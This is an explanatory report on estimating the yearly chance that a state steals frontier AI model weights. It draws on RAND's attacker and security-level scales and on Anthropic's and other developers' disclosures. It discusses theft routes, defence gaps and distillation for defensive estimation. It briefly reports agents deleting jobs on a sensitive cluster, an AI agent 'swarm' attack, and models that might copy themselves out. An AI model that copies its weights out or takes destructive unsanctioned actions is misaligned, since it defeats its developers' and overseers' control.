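# Estimating the yearly probability that a state steals frontier AI model weights

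## What is being estimated, and the scale of attackers and defences

The annual probability of state-level weight theft is the chance that, within a stated twelve months, a government's intelligence or military service, or a group working for the government, obtains a usable copy of a leading AI model's weights from the company that built the model. Weights are the numbers that store the abilities a model gained in training, and anyone who has them can run the model without the company's permission or knowledge. The probability matters to anyone deciding how much to spend on guarding a model, or whether present defences are good enough to build it. Developers have so far published security levels rather than yearly odds, which causes much confusion because a security level describes defences but is easily mistaken for a forecast.

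### What the weights are, and what a copy gives

A large language model is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Its architecture, the plan of which operations happen in which order, takes up little space compared with the numbers that go into those operations. A developer starts training with more or less random numbers and has computers adjust them repeatedly until the model predicts text well. The adjusted numbers are the weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) uses the word for everything a model learns in training, and puts the files for frontier models (the most capable of their day) in the terabytes. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, published the report in May of that year. Nevo, Lahav and colleagues interviewed 32 people from AI companies, the security industry and government, and drew up two scales that later writers have adopted, one for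 attackers and one for defences.

Whoever steals model weights avoids the cost of training them and pays only to run them, which is cheap by comparison. Estimates that RAND collected put the training cost of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, at $78 million and that of Google's Gemini Ultra at nearly $200 million. Both models are now several generations old, and training costs were already climbing fast. Running a trained model cost less than half a US cent per thousand tokens at the time (a token is roughly three quarters of a word). At that rate, the cost of training GPT-4 once would have paid for more than 15 trillion tokens of output.

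A thief also escapes the developer's safeguards. The developer can monitor what customers ask and cut them off, but not once someone runs the model on their own machines. Developers also train their models to decline certain requests, but a little further training (fine-tuning) can undo this. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, discussed both kinds of safeguard in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*.

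According to RAND, a state that stole the weights would still need computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture. The amount of computing power depends on the purpose, since putting a few hundred questions to the model takes far less hardware than running thousands of copies at once. The architecture is so much smaller than the weights that an engineer can memorise it, and an attacker might work it out from the structure of the weights anyway. Nevo added in the interview that the state would also need some skill in machine learning, but he considered all these requirements minor compared with producing the weights oneself. That seems right for a state with its own AI industry.

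It is less clear how long a stolen model stays valuable. Better models soon follow, which reduces the thief's gain in economic competition between countries, although Nevo thought a theft might still put the thief years ahead of where it would otherwise have been. If the concern is that someone will use the model to do serious harm, better successors don't help, because the stolen copy keeps its capabilities and the developer can't recall it.

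The annual probability covers only the theft of weights. A state that learned a company's methods from a talkative researcher would not count, though it would have gained something, perhaps a lot. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND follow-up, separately treats the techniques and know-how that go into making better models. A thief can use stolen weights at once, whereas a stolen training technique helps only a thief with the chips, data and engineers to train a model, though it may remain useful for several generations. Some of the most valuable techniques could be learned by overhearing a phone call. A terabyte of weights takes a little over two hours to send at one gigabit per second and about three months at one megabit per second, so a defender who controls the connection has a chance to notice the transfer or make it hopelessly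 slow.

### Five classes of attacking operation

Attackers differ so much that a single probability of theft by "a hacker" would mean very little. Nevo and colleagues therefore sort operations into five operational capacity categories, OC1 to OC5, by their people, time, money and prior access.

| Category | People | Time | Budget | What the attackers start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access |
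| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major infrastructure; for insiders, access to sensitive resources instead |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover and intercepted communications |
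| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

The figures are rough upper limits on a continuous scale, and each category includes the capabilities of the weaker ones. OC3 includes both a criminal gang of ten and a single disgruntled researcher who has far less skill and money but already works inside the company. Nevo and colleagues group them because robust defence against either takes a comparable investment, though the measures only partly overlap.

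OC4 and OC5 differ from the other categories in more than budget. The budgets cover only the specific operation, and a state can also use tools and access it already has. A criminal group, for example, has to find or buy zero-days, which are software flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that Chinese rules oblige any researcher or organisation with a footprint in China to report the flaws they find to the government, which, he said, passes them on to its hacking units.

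The categories describe operations, though their names sound like kinds of people. One intelligence service can run a modest operation against one company and an enormous one against another in the same month, so "state-level" covers at least two quite different threats. According to Nevo and colleagues, the top cyber-capable nations can each carry out OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, while OC5 includes only the most capable states' handful of highest-priority operations. For comparison, RAND cites press reports that American spy agencies mounted 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011.

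The figure of a hundred operations a year is a capacity for attacks on all targets, including every ministry, arms maker and telephone company in the world that a state might care about, not just AI developers. Still, an estimate based only on billion-dollar operations leaves out the cheaper attacks that states can afford to repeat.

### Five levels of defence

The scale of defences mirrors the scale of attackers. Nevo and colleagues listed 38 ways of getting at model weights, from phishing and bribery to armed break-in, and asked their experts which categories of operation could realistically use each one. A protective measure then went into the lowest security level at which the attackers in question could use the method it guards against. Each level also includes all the measures of the levels beneath it. Each definition joins a promise, given here in the authors' exact words, to the attackers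 it covers:

| Level | A system that … | Attackers covered |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | can likely thwart | amateur attempts (OC1) |
| SL2 | can likely thwart most | professionals looking for easy openings, with moderate effort or no particular target (OC2) |
| SL3 | can likely thwart | cybercrime syndicates or insider threats (OC3) |
| SL4 | can likely thwart most | standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions (OC4) |
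| SL5 | could plausibly be claimed to thwart most | the few operations that the most capable states put first (OC5) |

The SL4 entry in the middle column covers only "most" operations, so some OC4 operations may succeed against a system that fully meets SL4. The wording for SL5 is weaker than "likely".

SL1 means sensible use of commercial security products. SL2 requires applying good industry practice without gaps and keeping the weights on servers, never on laptops, but it does not cover insider threats. The differences that matter for state theft begin above SL2.

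SL3 reduces the number of people who can access the weights and requires those who still have access to use software that resists copying. It also adds a programme to detect disloyal staff and a second, independent layer of security in case the first fails.

SL4 isolates the machines that store the weights and moves the critical protections from software into hardware, including a physical cap on how fast data can leave, set at three months per terabyte. It calls for four independent layers of protection, on the assumption that a state has a stock of zero-days and will get through some of the layers.

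SL5 keeps the weights, except those serving customers, on a network with no outside connection. It requires supervision for everyone who goes near the weights and protection equal to what the US government requires for its most closely held secrets. It also raises the number of independent security layers to eight.

In 2024 RAND stated that "Achieving SL5 is currently not possible" and expected that companies would need help from the national security community to get there. SL5 was still at the planning stage in March 2026, when a non-profit task force of engineers and security strategists published a first draft of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The draft keeps RAND's OC5 attacker unchanged, with a thousand people and a billion dollars. It describes sealed enclaves for the weights inside a network that is cut off from the internet. A physical limit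 on outgoing bandwidth is meant to hold even if everything else fails, and any larger transfer has to travel on encrypted disks. The draft concentrates on what takes years to arrange, such as buildings and custom hardware, so that companies could have SL5 within reach by 2028 or 2029.

### Why a level is not a probability

A security level is defined by a set of defences and the attacker they should stop. It doesn't determine the probability of theft over a given period, which also depends on who attacks, how often and how hard. If a developer keeps SL3 defences for two years while its models become good enough that a major power makes stealing them a top priority, the yearly chance of theft may multiply even though the security level stays the same. A developer with weak defences has a low security level, but its chance of theft is also low if nobody wants its model.

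RAND's framework deliberately leaves the attacker's intentions open. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe their extension of it as a tool for working out what it would take for an organisation to protect something against an adversary of a given capability. Whether that adversary will attack this year, and how many attempts it will make, are separate questions.

The number of attempts matters a great deal because small chances add up. Nevo gave Rodriguez and Harris an example with insiders. Suppose the head of an AI company gives fifty employees full access to the weights and is 98 percent sure that each one will stay honest. The chance that all fifty do is 0.98^50, or about 36 percent, so the chance that somebody leaks the weights is almost two-thirds. This calculation assumes the fifty act independently and does not specify how long a leak would take. Nevo doubted that any chief executive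 has fifty employees they could trust that much.

The same arithmetic applies to operations from outside, as Nevo and colleagues note when explaining their scores for how feasible each method of attack is. In an invented example, a system that stops 19 out of 20 OC4 operations surely fits the description "can likely thwart most", so a company using it could truthfully claim SL4 however many it faces. If it faces one such operation in a year, the chance of theft that year is 5 percent. If it faces ten, each with the same independent chance of success, the chance is about 40 percent.

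"SL4" can also mean two things. By definition, an SL4 system stops most OC4 operations, but people often use the term for RAND's benchmark, the list of measures its experts thought such a system would need at a minimum. A company can implement every measure on the list and still fail to stop most OC4 operations, and RAND acknowledges that judging which real systems meet which level is difficult and even controversial.

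The experts behind the lists disagreed widely about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Two of them could therefore agree on every detail of a company's security and still give very different odds of theft. Nevo said in the press release from RAND (2024) that security "is never perfect", and RAND presents the benchmarks as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

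Levels are still useful to someone who wants a probability, because a credible account of a company's defences is about the best evidence an outsider can hope for on the chance that a given operation succeeds. But it is one of several inputs, and turning them into a yearly figure fit for officials to use takes several steps. The estimator first defines the event, the attacker and the period, since two people arguing over 5 percent and 30 percent may be talking about different thefts. Next, they build the figure from the expected number of serious operations and the chance that each succeeds, and check it against past breaches of comparable targets, because no state theft of frontier weights has been publicly confirmed. Much of the input is expert judgement, so the estimator has to calibrate it by finding out how often events happen when these experts call them 10 percent likely. Finally,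 the estimator revises the figure as attackers and defences change, and states it in numbers and words that leave little room for misreading.

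## Find out what developers have disclosed

No leading AI developer appears to have published a yearly probability that a state will steal its model weights. The companies publish policies on which safeguards a model needs, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also publishes regular reports on the risks its models pose. These documents show which attackers a company claims to stop and, often more usefully, which it leaves out. Anthropic has disclosed much more than its competitors, so it is the best company to examine in detail.

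### The attackers that Anthropic's standard leaves out

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties the strength of the company's safeguards, graded by AI Safety Level (ASL), to how dangerous its models are. In May 2025 the company applied ASL-3 for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains how. The company hadn't established that Opus 4 needed ASL-3, but it couldn't rule that out because the model did much better than its predecessor on tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Despite their similar names, ASL-3 and RAND's SL3 belong to different scales and cover different attackers.

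The security half of the standard requires Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Version 2.2 of the policy, which applied at the time, put these attackers on either side of the line:

| Attacker | Does ASL-3 cover it? |
|---|---|
| Hacktivists, criminal hackers, organised cybercrime, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams | Yes |
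| Employees without access to the systems that process weights | Yes |
| State programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques | Yes |
| Employees who have such access or can request it, and employees whom a state has compromised | No |
| State programmes that target Anthropic specifically, for example through new attack chains or a recruited insider | No |
| About ten non-state groups with state-level resources or backing that can build new attacks from zero-days | No |

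ASL-3 covers untargeted state operations, such as a phishing campaign sent to half the technology industry or a scan of the whole internet for machines with a known flaw. But an intelligence service that wants a particular model will target the company that has it, so nearly all the operations that matter for the annual probability fall outside the standard. Anthropic can still truthfully claim protection against "most attackers" because criminals vastly outnumber intelligence services, but that description is based on the number of attackers, not on how likely each one is to succeed.

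Anthropic left the targeted state programmes and the ten or so well-resourced groups out of ASL-3's scope on the grounds that further testing should confirm the model wouldn't add much to their ability to do harm. That is reasonable given the purpose of ASL-3, because the company was worried about people with an undergraduate's grasp of science using the model to make a weapon, and a government with its own weapons laboratories has little need for that help. But a government might still want the model for hacking or to help its own AI industry catch up, so the exclusion has no bearing on how likely it is to try to steal it.

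ASL-3 leaves out "sophisticated" insiders, whom Anthropic defines as people who have lasting access to the systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. The definition is based on access rather than skill, so it includes a junior engineer who can ask for an hour on one of those systems but not an expert hacker in the accounts department, who counts as a basic insider. A foreign service looking for someone to bribe or threaten would naturally start with the people ASL-3 leaves out. RAND's SL3 covers insiders with access, so a company could fully meet ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3.

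### What the 2025 controls do

Anthropic planned its defences around six routes to the weights: employees' devices, suppliers' software, break-ins and coercion, cloud systems, turning limited access into full access, and the final step of copying the data out. It introduced more than 100 new controls.

Anthropic considered its limits on outgoing traffic the most experimental of the security measures it disclosed. These limits rely on the weights being very large, and in May 2025 they were still "preliminary". Anthropic expected to tighten them over time until even an intruder deep inside its systems would find it very difficult to get the weights out undetected. The company thought it might eventually have to move the weights to a network with no outside connection.

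Another control makes a single stolen account much less useful. An employee who needs the weights has to authenticate with a physical key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request, and the permission expires automatically. Anthropic also lets only approved software run on staff computers. It says this blocks "less sophisticated malware", but a state would use more sophisticated malware.

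Anthropic also staged simulated attacks on itself and hired outside testers, but it didn't report how often they succeeded. It did report that 5.2 percent of its employees worked on security or closely related jobs, near the bottom of the 5 to 10 percent that its policy anticipated. That figure measures effort, and even a rough success rate for simulated OC4 operations would be far more useful for estimating the probability of theft.

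### The dispute over cloud providers

Anthropic also depends on other companies' security. According to its *Risk Report* (2026), customers can reach its main models through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Copies of the weights are therefore presumably stored on machines that other companies' staff maintain.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued there in November 2025 that Anthropic was probably in breach of its own policy. He reasoned that weights are at best as safe as the data centres that hold them. ASL-3 covers corporate espionage teams, and Anthropic had made no exception for teams at the companies that host its models. Some of those companies compete with it in AI and have staff with deep access to their own machines. Habryka argued that if a determined team inside a cloud provider could take the weights, Anthropic wasn't highly protected against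 corporate espionage. Jason Clinton, of Anthropic's security team, replied on the forum that the company applied ASL-3 protections in every environment where it deployed models, including clouds, and had made no exceptions. He said he couldn't discuss particular partnerships.

The written requirements support Clinton's position. In 2025 Anthropic required its partners to have equivalent controls, including protection against their own insiders and a logical separation between systems. Habryka doubted whether any such controls would hold against the people who run the machines, and outsiders can't check that.

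Both men were arguing about corporate spies. ASL-3 has never covered state programmes aimed at Anthropic, and a cloud technician working for a foreign intelligence service would be part of one. Even if Clinton was right on every point, the estimator would still have to count recruiting such a technician as a route open to a state. A list of Anthropic's own employees with access to the weights would also understate how many people a state could usefully recruit, because it would leave out cloud staff.

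### The 2026 policy and the February report

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. Version 3 keeps the ASL labels but drops the fixed list of controls for each one, which the company had found too rigid. It also separates what Anthropic commits to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and protection against the strongest state attackers is now a recommendation. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer waits until its defences are ready while others continue, the companies with the weakest protections will set the pace of development.

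Theft is another reason to treat the problem as shared. A state that wants a frontier model can steal one from whichever company has the weakest security, so one company's expensive defences may only lead the state to target another company. Neither argument lowers the chance that a state steals Anthropic's model weights this year.

Under the new policy, the company publishes a risk report every three to six months. The February report rates four risks: sabotage by the models themselves, automated research, known chemical or biological weapons, and novel ones. It doesn't rate state theft of weights, so the "low" and "very low" ratings at the front of the report don't apply to theft. The report treats weight security as a safeguard against weapons misuse and covers it in a separate appendix.

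In that appendix, Anthropic describes a programme meant to protect its weights against "most non-state attackers". The programme doesn't cover sophisticated insiders or nation-states capable of things like new zero-day attack chains, because defence against them "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". In 2025, Anthropic had instead excluded targeted state attacks on the grounds that a state would gain little extra power to do harm. The February 2026 admission that its defences weren't good enough is much more useful to an estimator, because it bears directly on the chance that a serious state operation would succeed.

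It is also no longer clear whether Anthropic claims to stop a state's untargeted campaigns. One appendix excludes only state programmes that specifically target the company, but the appendix on weight security limits ASL-3 to defending against non-state actors and unsophisticated insiders.

Anthropic lists ten notable controls, several of which it had already described in 2025. Others limit what an attacker can do with stolen credentials. Staff with privileged cloud accounts have to log in again every hour, only approved devices can connect to systems that hold weights, and the network rejects sensitive operations from unapproved locations even when the credentials are valid. Technical restrictions also prevent anyone from writing the weights to storage outside the company's perimeter. These controls would stop a thief who had only one password, but a state with several months and a stock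 of zero-days would look for ways around each of them, and the list doesn't show how long that would take.

### What the August report concedes

Anthropic's next risk report came out on 14 August 2026. The security blog rud.is, in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), found that sophisticated insiders and nation-states with new zero-day chains were still out of scope. Anthropic added that no frontier developer, itself included, currently meets the bar for stopping them. The company knows its own defences far better than its rivals', so its statement about itself deserves more weight.

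The later version still listed the ten controls, but Anthropic had blacked out caveats on six of them without indicating which six, according to rud.is. In February, the public version had one marked redaction, on the rule that a second person must approve access. There are good reasons not to publish a security system's weak points, but the caveats are what an estimator would most like to read. Without them, the list probably makes the defences look stronger than they are.

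Rud.is also relays three reasons Anthropic gave for expecting the problem to get harder. First, new computing capacity keeps arriving from providers whose security varies in quality, which gives attackers more places to try. Second, models are improving faster than defences, so motivated attackers outpace what the company can reliably stop. Third, theft becomes more attractive as other ways of copying a model's abilities get harder. A rival can train its own model on a better model's answers, a practice called distillation, but Anthropic now makes this harder by checking customers more strictly and disguising some of the output a copier would want. If Anthropic is right, both the attempt rate and the success probability are rising, and last year's estimate is too low for this year.

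The August report also describes what a thief would get. Anthropic held back a model called Mythos 5 from general release because its own tests showed a leap in offensive hacking ability, and it sells the public a version called Fable 5 with stricter filters. rud.is notes that the two have identical weights. The filters are separate software that blocks dangerous requests, so anyone who copied Fable 5's weights would have Mythos 5. A state's hacking units would presumably want the model for its offensive hacking ability, yet that isn't one of the four dangers the company formally rates.

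Anthropic also has a model, known only as Model 2, that is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and that it doesn't plan to release. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought its theft would be "extremely bad" and objected that the company excludes nation-states from the attackers it protects against. Rud.is gave Anthropic some credit for saying so openly. Both reactions are fair, because the disclosure is unusually candid and describes a weakness.

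Some incidents in the report show how access can leak without theft of weights. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained a key to several models, including an early version of Mythos, which they could reach for about two weeks. Anthropic shut them out within 90 minutes of learning of the problem and found no access to weights. In another case, an employee whose AI use nobody was logging set software agents to work on a cluster with very sensitive resources, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. The company noticed because the jobs were missing. According to rud.is, automated monitoring still doesn't cover every employee and every use of those clusters. These were failures to monitor AI agents and customer access rather than failures to detect a thief on the network, so they are only indirect evidence about theft.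 But they suggest that an estimator shouldn't assume that monitoring covers everything.

In its coverage of the August report, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Axios reported that Anthropic had raised a risk from "very low" to "low". The rating concerned misalignment, meaning harmful behaviour by the models themselves, but a reader could easily mistake it for the company's view of all its risks, including theft.

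### A yearly figure for a different danger

Anthropic does publish numerical odds for at least one other catastrophe. Its August report estimated the chance that someone develops and uses a novel biological weapon far more damaging than COVID-19. According to thezvi, the company put the chance that a given actor makes an attempt at 1 to 10 percent, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1 to 10 percent, and the chance that a successfully developed weapon is used at 5 to 20 percent per decade. It treated 1 in 50 per decade, or about 0.2 percent a year, as the high end, and mentioned estimates as low as 1 in 20,000.

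The three high figures multiply to 1 in 500 for a single actor, and the three low ones to 1 in 200,000. Anthropic's overall range is ten times higher at both ends, which is consistent with counting about ten actors. Thezvi thought several of the inputs were too low, and was suspicious of a figure as small as 0.2 percent a year from such an uncertain model. He could make these objections only because Anthropic had published its inputs.

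An estimate of weight theft needs the same kinds of input, and Anthropic can judge better than any outsider how likely an attempt on its own systems is to succeed. It may have good reasons not to publish that figure, since attackers could also use it to decide whether an operation was worth the money.

### Where Anthropic's plans stand

Anthropic publishes its plans in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which it last revised on 19 October 2026. Its main security goal is to carry out "a strong majority" of a list of key improvements by 1 July 2027. The company shares the full roadmap only with full-time employees, its board and the trust that oversees it. In October it added goals for the physical security of data centres, which matters more now that it is building its own.

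The roadmap also shows some wavering by Anthropic over isolated networks, which RAND's SL5 requires. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that they were feasible within one to two years, which is when it thought powerful AI might arrive. By October it had built prototype environments to find out how much isolation would reduce productivity, but it had done little work on the physical security they would need. It planned to move some of the systems that run its models into isolated environments "in the near future". So someone estimating the probability of theft in 2027 should expect better defences than in 2026, but not SL5.

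Anthropic writes of its current protections that it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers". It promises to keep its measures rigorous but only hopes that this will be enough.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other large developers have published less about which attackers they expect to stop. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires stronger security once a model reaches "High" capability in an area such as biology or hacking. OpenAI lists kinds of controls, including layered defences, access management and audits, but doesn't specify which attackers they should stop or claim a RAND level. Outsiders therefore have less information than they do about Anthropic, and the lack of a stated exclusion for states doesn't mean OpenAI is protected against them.

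Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale directly. The 2025 versions of its Frontier Safety Framework recommend roughly SL2 for most kinds of misuse, SL3 for a model that greatly speeds up AI research, and SL4 for one that could fully automate it. Google DeepMind addresses these recommendations to the field as a whole. They don't describe the security Google has built, so the SL4 recommendation doesn't mean that Google can stop most standard state operations.

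In its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, Meta promises to restrict access to its most dangerous models to a small number of experts and to prevent their theft as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable. This commits Meta to making an effort, but it doesn't specify which attackers Meta should be able to stop or what level of security it should reach. Meta has also publicly released the weights of many of its models, so a state has no need to steal those.

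xAI claims in its August 2025 Risk Management Framework that its security is sufficient to prevent a motivated non-state actor from stealing its critical model information. The claim is unusually blunt, but it does not cover theft by states.

None of the four attaches a probability to theft. SaferAI, a French non-profit that grades the companies' frameworks, criticised them for lacking quantitative thresholds for containment, its term for measures that keep a model from getting out. Such a threshold might require that the yearly chance of theft by an OC4 operation stay below 2 percent. An auditor could then ask for the evidence, and an official could ask whether 2 percent was low enough, which is hard to do with a phrase like "highly protected".

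### The Financial Times account

The most specific public rating of the companies' defences comes from the Financial Times, which reported on 4 December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic stood at or just below level 3 of RAND's five security levels. It cited security assessments and two unnamed people familiar with the matter. Reuters, in an account carried by Daily Sabah, said it couldn't independently verify the report and that neither company immediately answered its request for comment.

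The only person to rate the two companies' security on the record was Brianna Rosen, who has researched it and used to work for the National Security Council at the White House. She said the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3" (Gupta, *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*), which she considered well below what a company needs against a state like China. She thought the remedy would include cutting systems off from outside networks, tightening control of suppliers and giving fewer employees access to the weights, all of which could slow the development of new models. She also thought the companies would need the government's help, including classified threat assessments. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the companies could do much more and that the government should require it.

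The companies disputed little in their replies. Anthropic told the newspaper that it had invested significantly in protecting its weights and that the problem required continued cooperation between companies and governments. Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic*, a Greek summary of the story, adds OpenAI's reply that security is among its main priorities and that it has many layers of protection, some of which use AI. Neither reply, as reported, includes a security level.

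The assessments are not public, so outsiders don't know who made them, when, or whether "level 3" meant RAND's definition or its checklist of measures. Rosen may have drawn on the same assessments as the unnamed sources, in which case her view is not separate confirmation. But the rating fits what Anthropic had already disclosed. The company's standard leaves out every insider with access to the weights, so it would be expected to fall somewhat short of SL3. Outsiders learn more from the report about OpenAI, which had disclosed much less.

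Gupta says the rating means that the defences can deter criminals but may not stop sophisticated state operations. The claim about criminals is generous, because a company just below SL3 hasn't reached the level meant to stop crime syndicates. The rating is a reason to doubt that either company would stop most OC4 operations, but we can't tell from it whether one such operation would have a 20 percent or an 80 percent chance of success.

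The rating may also have already been going out of date when it appeared. That same week, OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that their unreleased models had helped find weaknesses in widely used encryption, and that they had "tightened security around our most capable models". They didn't explain how. The discovery gives foreign intelligence services a new reason to want those models, so attempts to steal them may well have increased as security improved.

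## Define the event, the attacker and the period

The public record contains no thefts of leading AI models or as many as two, depending on what one counts. In 2024 RAND wrote that at least one and arguably two models had irreversibly leaked while among the most capable of their time, citing a Meta model and a Mistral model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. These statements can both be true because a leak need not be a theft. Nobody has shown that a state was behind either leak. An estimator has to decide what counts before using evidence about a company's defences to estimate a yearly probability.

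### The model and its copies

A "leading model" could be the best model a company sells, the best it has built, or anything it has trained recently. In *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect*, the forecasting site Metaculus asked whether the weights of "any AI system" from a frontier lab would be stolen or leaked before 2030. That wording is so loose that the answer would be yes if an employee put an obsolete translation model online.

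The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues lets each company set a capability threshold and designate the models that pass it as "covered models". These can include models the company never releases, such as Anthropic's Model 2. But a company could lower its estimate of the probability of theft by covering fewer models, so it should publish its threshold.

The definition also needs to cover unfinished models. Mantic's forecasting question *Will a Russian actor be publicly attributed with stealing weights* includes stolen checkpoints (snapshots saved during training) if training the final model would take more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. That seems sensible, since a late checkpoint may be nearly as good as the finished model.

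The estimator also has to decide which copies of the weights to include. RAND considered five settings in which a company has to protect a model: training, research, internal use, service to customers, and deployment on another organisation's machines. One of the 38 routes to the weights that RAND lists is to find an extra copy with weaker protection. In *Security*, a talk for the research group FAR.AI, the speaker said that weights sometimes still sat on researchers' laptops. An accurate estimate for the main data centre alone could still leave out the copy that a state is most likely to steal.

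The stolen copy also has to be usable. A reasonable test is whether the thief can run the model at close to its original performance. Part of a weights file would generally fail this test, as would an encrypted file without the key. According to *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026), compressed weights are easier to steal, so a copy that has lost a little quality should still count.

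### Access and know-how

A state can benefit from a model without copying it. In a discussion under the LessWrong post *When AI 10x's AI R&D, What Do We Do*, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, listed weight theft, theft of algorithmic secrets and unauthorised internal use as separate problems. His example of unauthorised use was a foreign adversary doing weapons research with the company's model on the company's own computers. That could be very damaging. The company could end it by shutting the intruder out, as Anthropic did with the contractors who reached an early version of Mythos, but it couldn't stop a thief from using a stolen copy.

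Theft of algorithmic knowledge needs its own estimate because the defences may differ. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that protects its weights at level 4 and its algorithmic insights at level 2, which would be reasonable if it thought the weights were the more likely target. It is also harder to know when such a theft has happened. A training recipe can exist in code, internal documents and its developers' memories, so a state may collect it in pieces over several years.

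The two thefts overlap somewhat. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that weights can reveal some of the techniques used to make them, while Banerjee argues in *Dave Banerjee's Shortform* that a thief would learn little about AI research from the weights alone. An estimator can count a theft of weights without settling how much else the thief learns from them.

### How distillation would change the count

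Distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, is the thing most likely to be included in the event by mistake. RAND's study covers "theft, copying, or mimicry" of weights and includes distillation among its 38 routes, so anyone who uses RAND's scope to define the event would count it.

The effect on the numbers would be enormous. In Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, the company attributed unauthorised distillation campaigns to seven Chinese AI developers since February. It gave totals for five of them:

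| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

The exchanges total about 190 million, though the periods differ too much for the sum to be a rate. The other two developers were SenseTime, which bought transcripts from data vendors, and MiniMax, which ran a service reselling access to American models through a shell company. Depending on which event is counted, the same company in the same year suffered no known state thefts of weights, seven distillation campaigns, or about 190 million unauthorised exchanges. If the event were "a Chinese organisation copies a frontier model's abilities", its annual probability would be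 close to 100 percent, which would not help anyone decide how to guard a server.

Anthropic made these attributions itself, and it competes with the companies it accuses. Alibaba didn't immediately respond to a request for comment, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic blocks Russian hackers, Chinese AI labs accused of misusing Claude* (2026). Even if every attribution is right, the campaigns don't count toward the annual probability, because nobody obtained the weights and Anthropic blamed companies rather than a government service.

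Distillation is still a serious loss. Anthropic found in its research that fewer exchanges than these could bring significant gains, and that the original model's safeguards don't carry over to the copy. But distillation gives the copier less than stolen weights would. Zhipu tried to distil the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Fable model and gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results, whereas a thief with Fable's weights wouldn't face those safeguards. The defences also differ. At SL3, RAND recommends limiting how many queries one set of credentials can make, but Alibaba's campaign used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts at its peak. SL4's physical cap on outgoing data wouldn't stop customers from reading the model's answers.

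### Which attackers and which developers

A company can change its security claims by redefining the attacker, without changing its defences. In May 2025, about a week before Anthropic announced its ASL-3 protections, it stopped requiring them to withstand employees who have access to systems that process weights. In *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform*, Greenblatt objected to weakening the requirement at the last minute. Anthropic called the change minor, but he wasn't sure it was, because outsiders didn't know what share of employees had such access. Leaving those employees out of a yearly estimate would also lower it without any change in defences, even if a foreign intelligence service were trying to recruit one of them.

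The estimator therefore has to include every route a state might use and then decide which states count. Mantic's question covers only Russia, and an attribution to unspecified "state-sponsored actors" isn't enough to resolve it yes. A joint theft by Russians and another country's hackers does count, so adding the probability from a matching question about China would count joint Russian-Chinese thefts twice.

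An estimate that excludes the developer's own government is easier to interpret, provided the developer labels it as covering only foreign states. Most of RAND's analysis of state attackers assumes a foreign country trying to copy the weights in secret, and RAND warns that companies have a much harder time protecting themselves from a state's intelligence services inside that state's territory.

The thief might also be an AI system. Metaculus' *Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm" in the July* concerns whether the AI agents involved in a July 2026 attack on the model-hosting company Hugging Face took any of OpenAI's weights. In September, 14 forecasters put the chance of confirmation at 7 percent. Thiergart and colleagues treat models that might copy themselves out as a kind of insider threat. A theft by an AI system belongs in a separate estimate unless the system was working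 for a government.

The probability also depends on whether it covers one developer or all of them. If five developers each face a 4 percent chance of theft in a year and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one loses its weights is 1 − 0.96^5, or about 18 percent. The real risks aren't independent, because a flaw in a shared supplier's product could expose several companies at once, and a state that has stolen one model may not bother with the next. A government worried about a rival getting any frontier model needs the industry-wide figure, while a company deciding what to spend on security needs the figure for itself alone.

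### Thefts that nobody discovers

Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. An estimate that counts only publicly known thefts could therefore be far below the real risk. If the chance of theft in a given year were 10 percent and one theft in five became public that year (both figures invented), the chance of a publicly known theft would be 2 percent.

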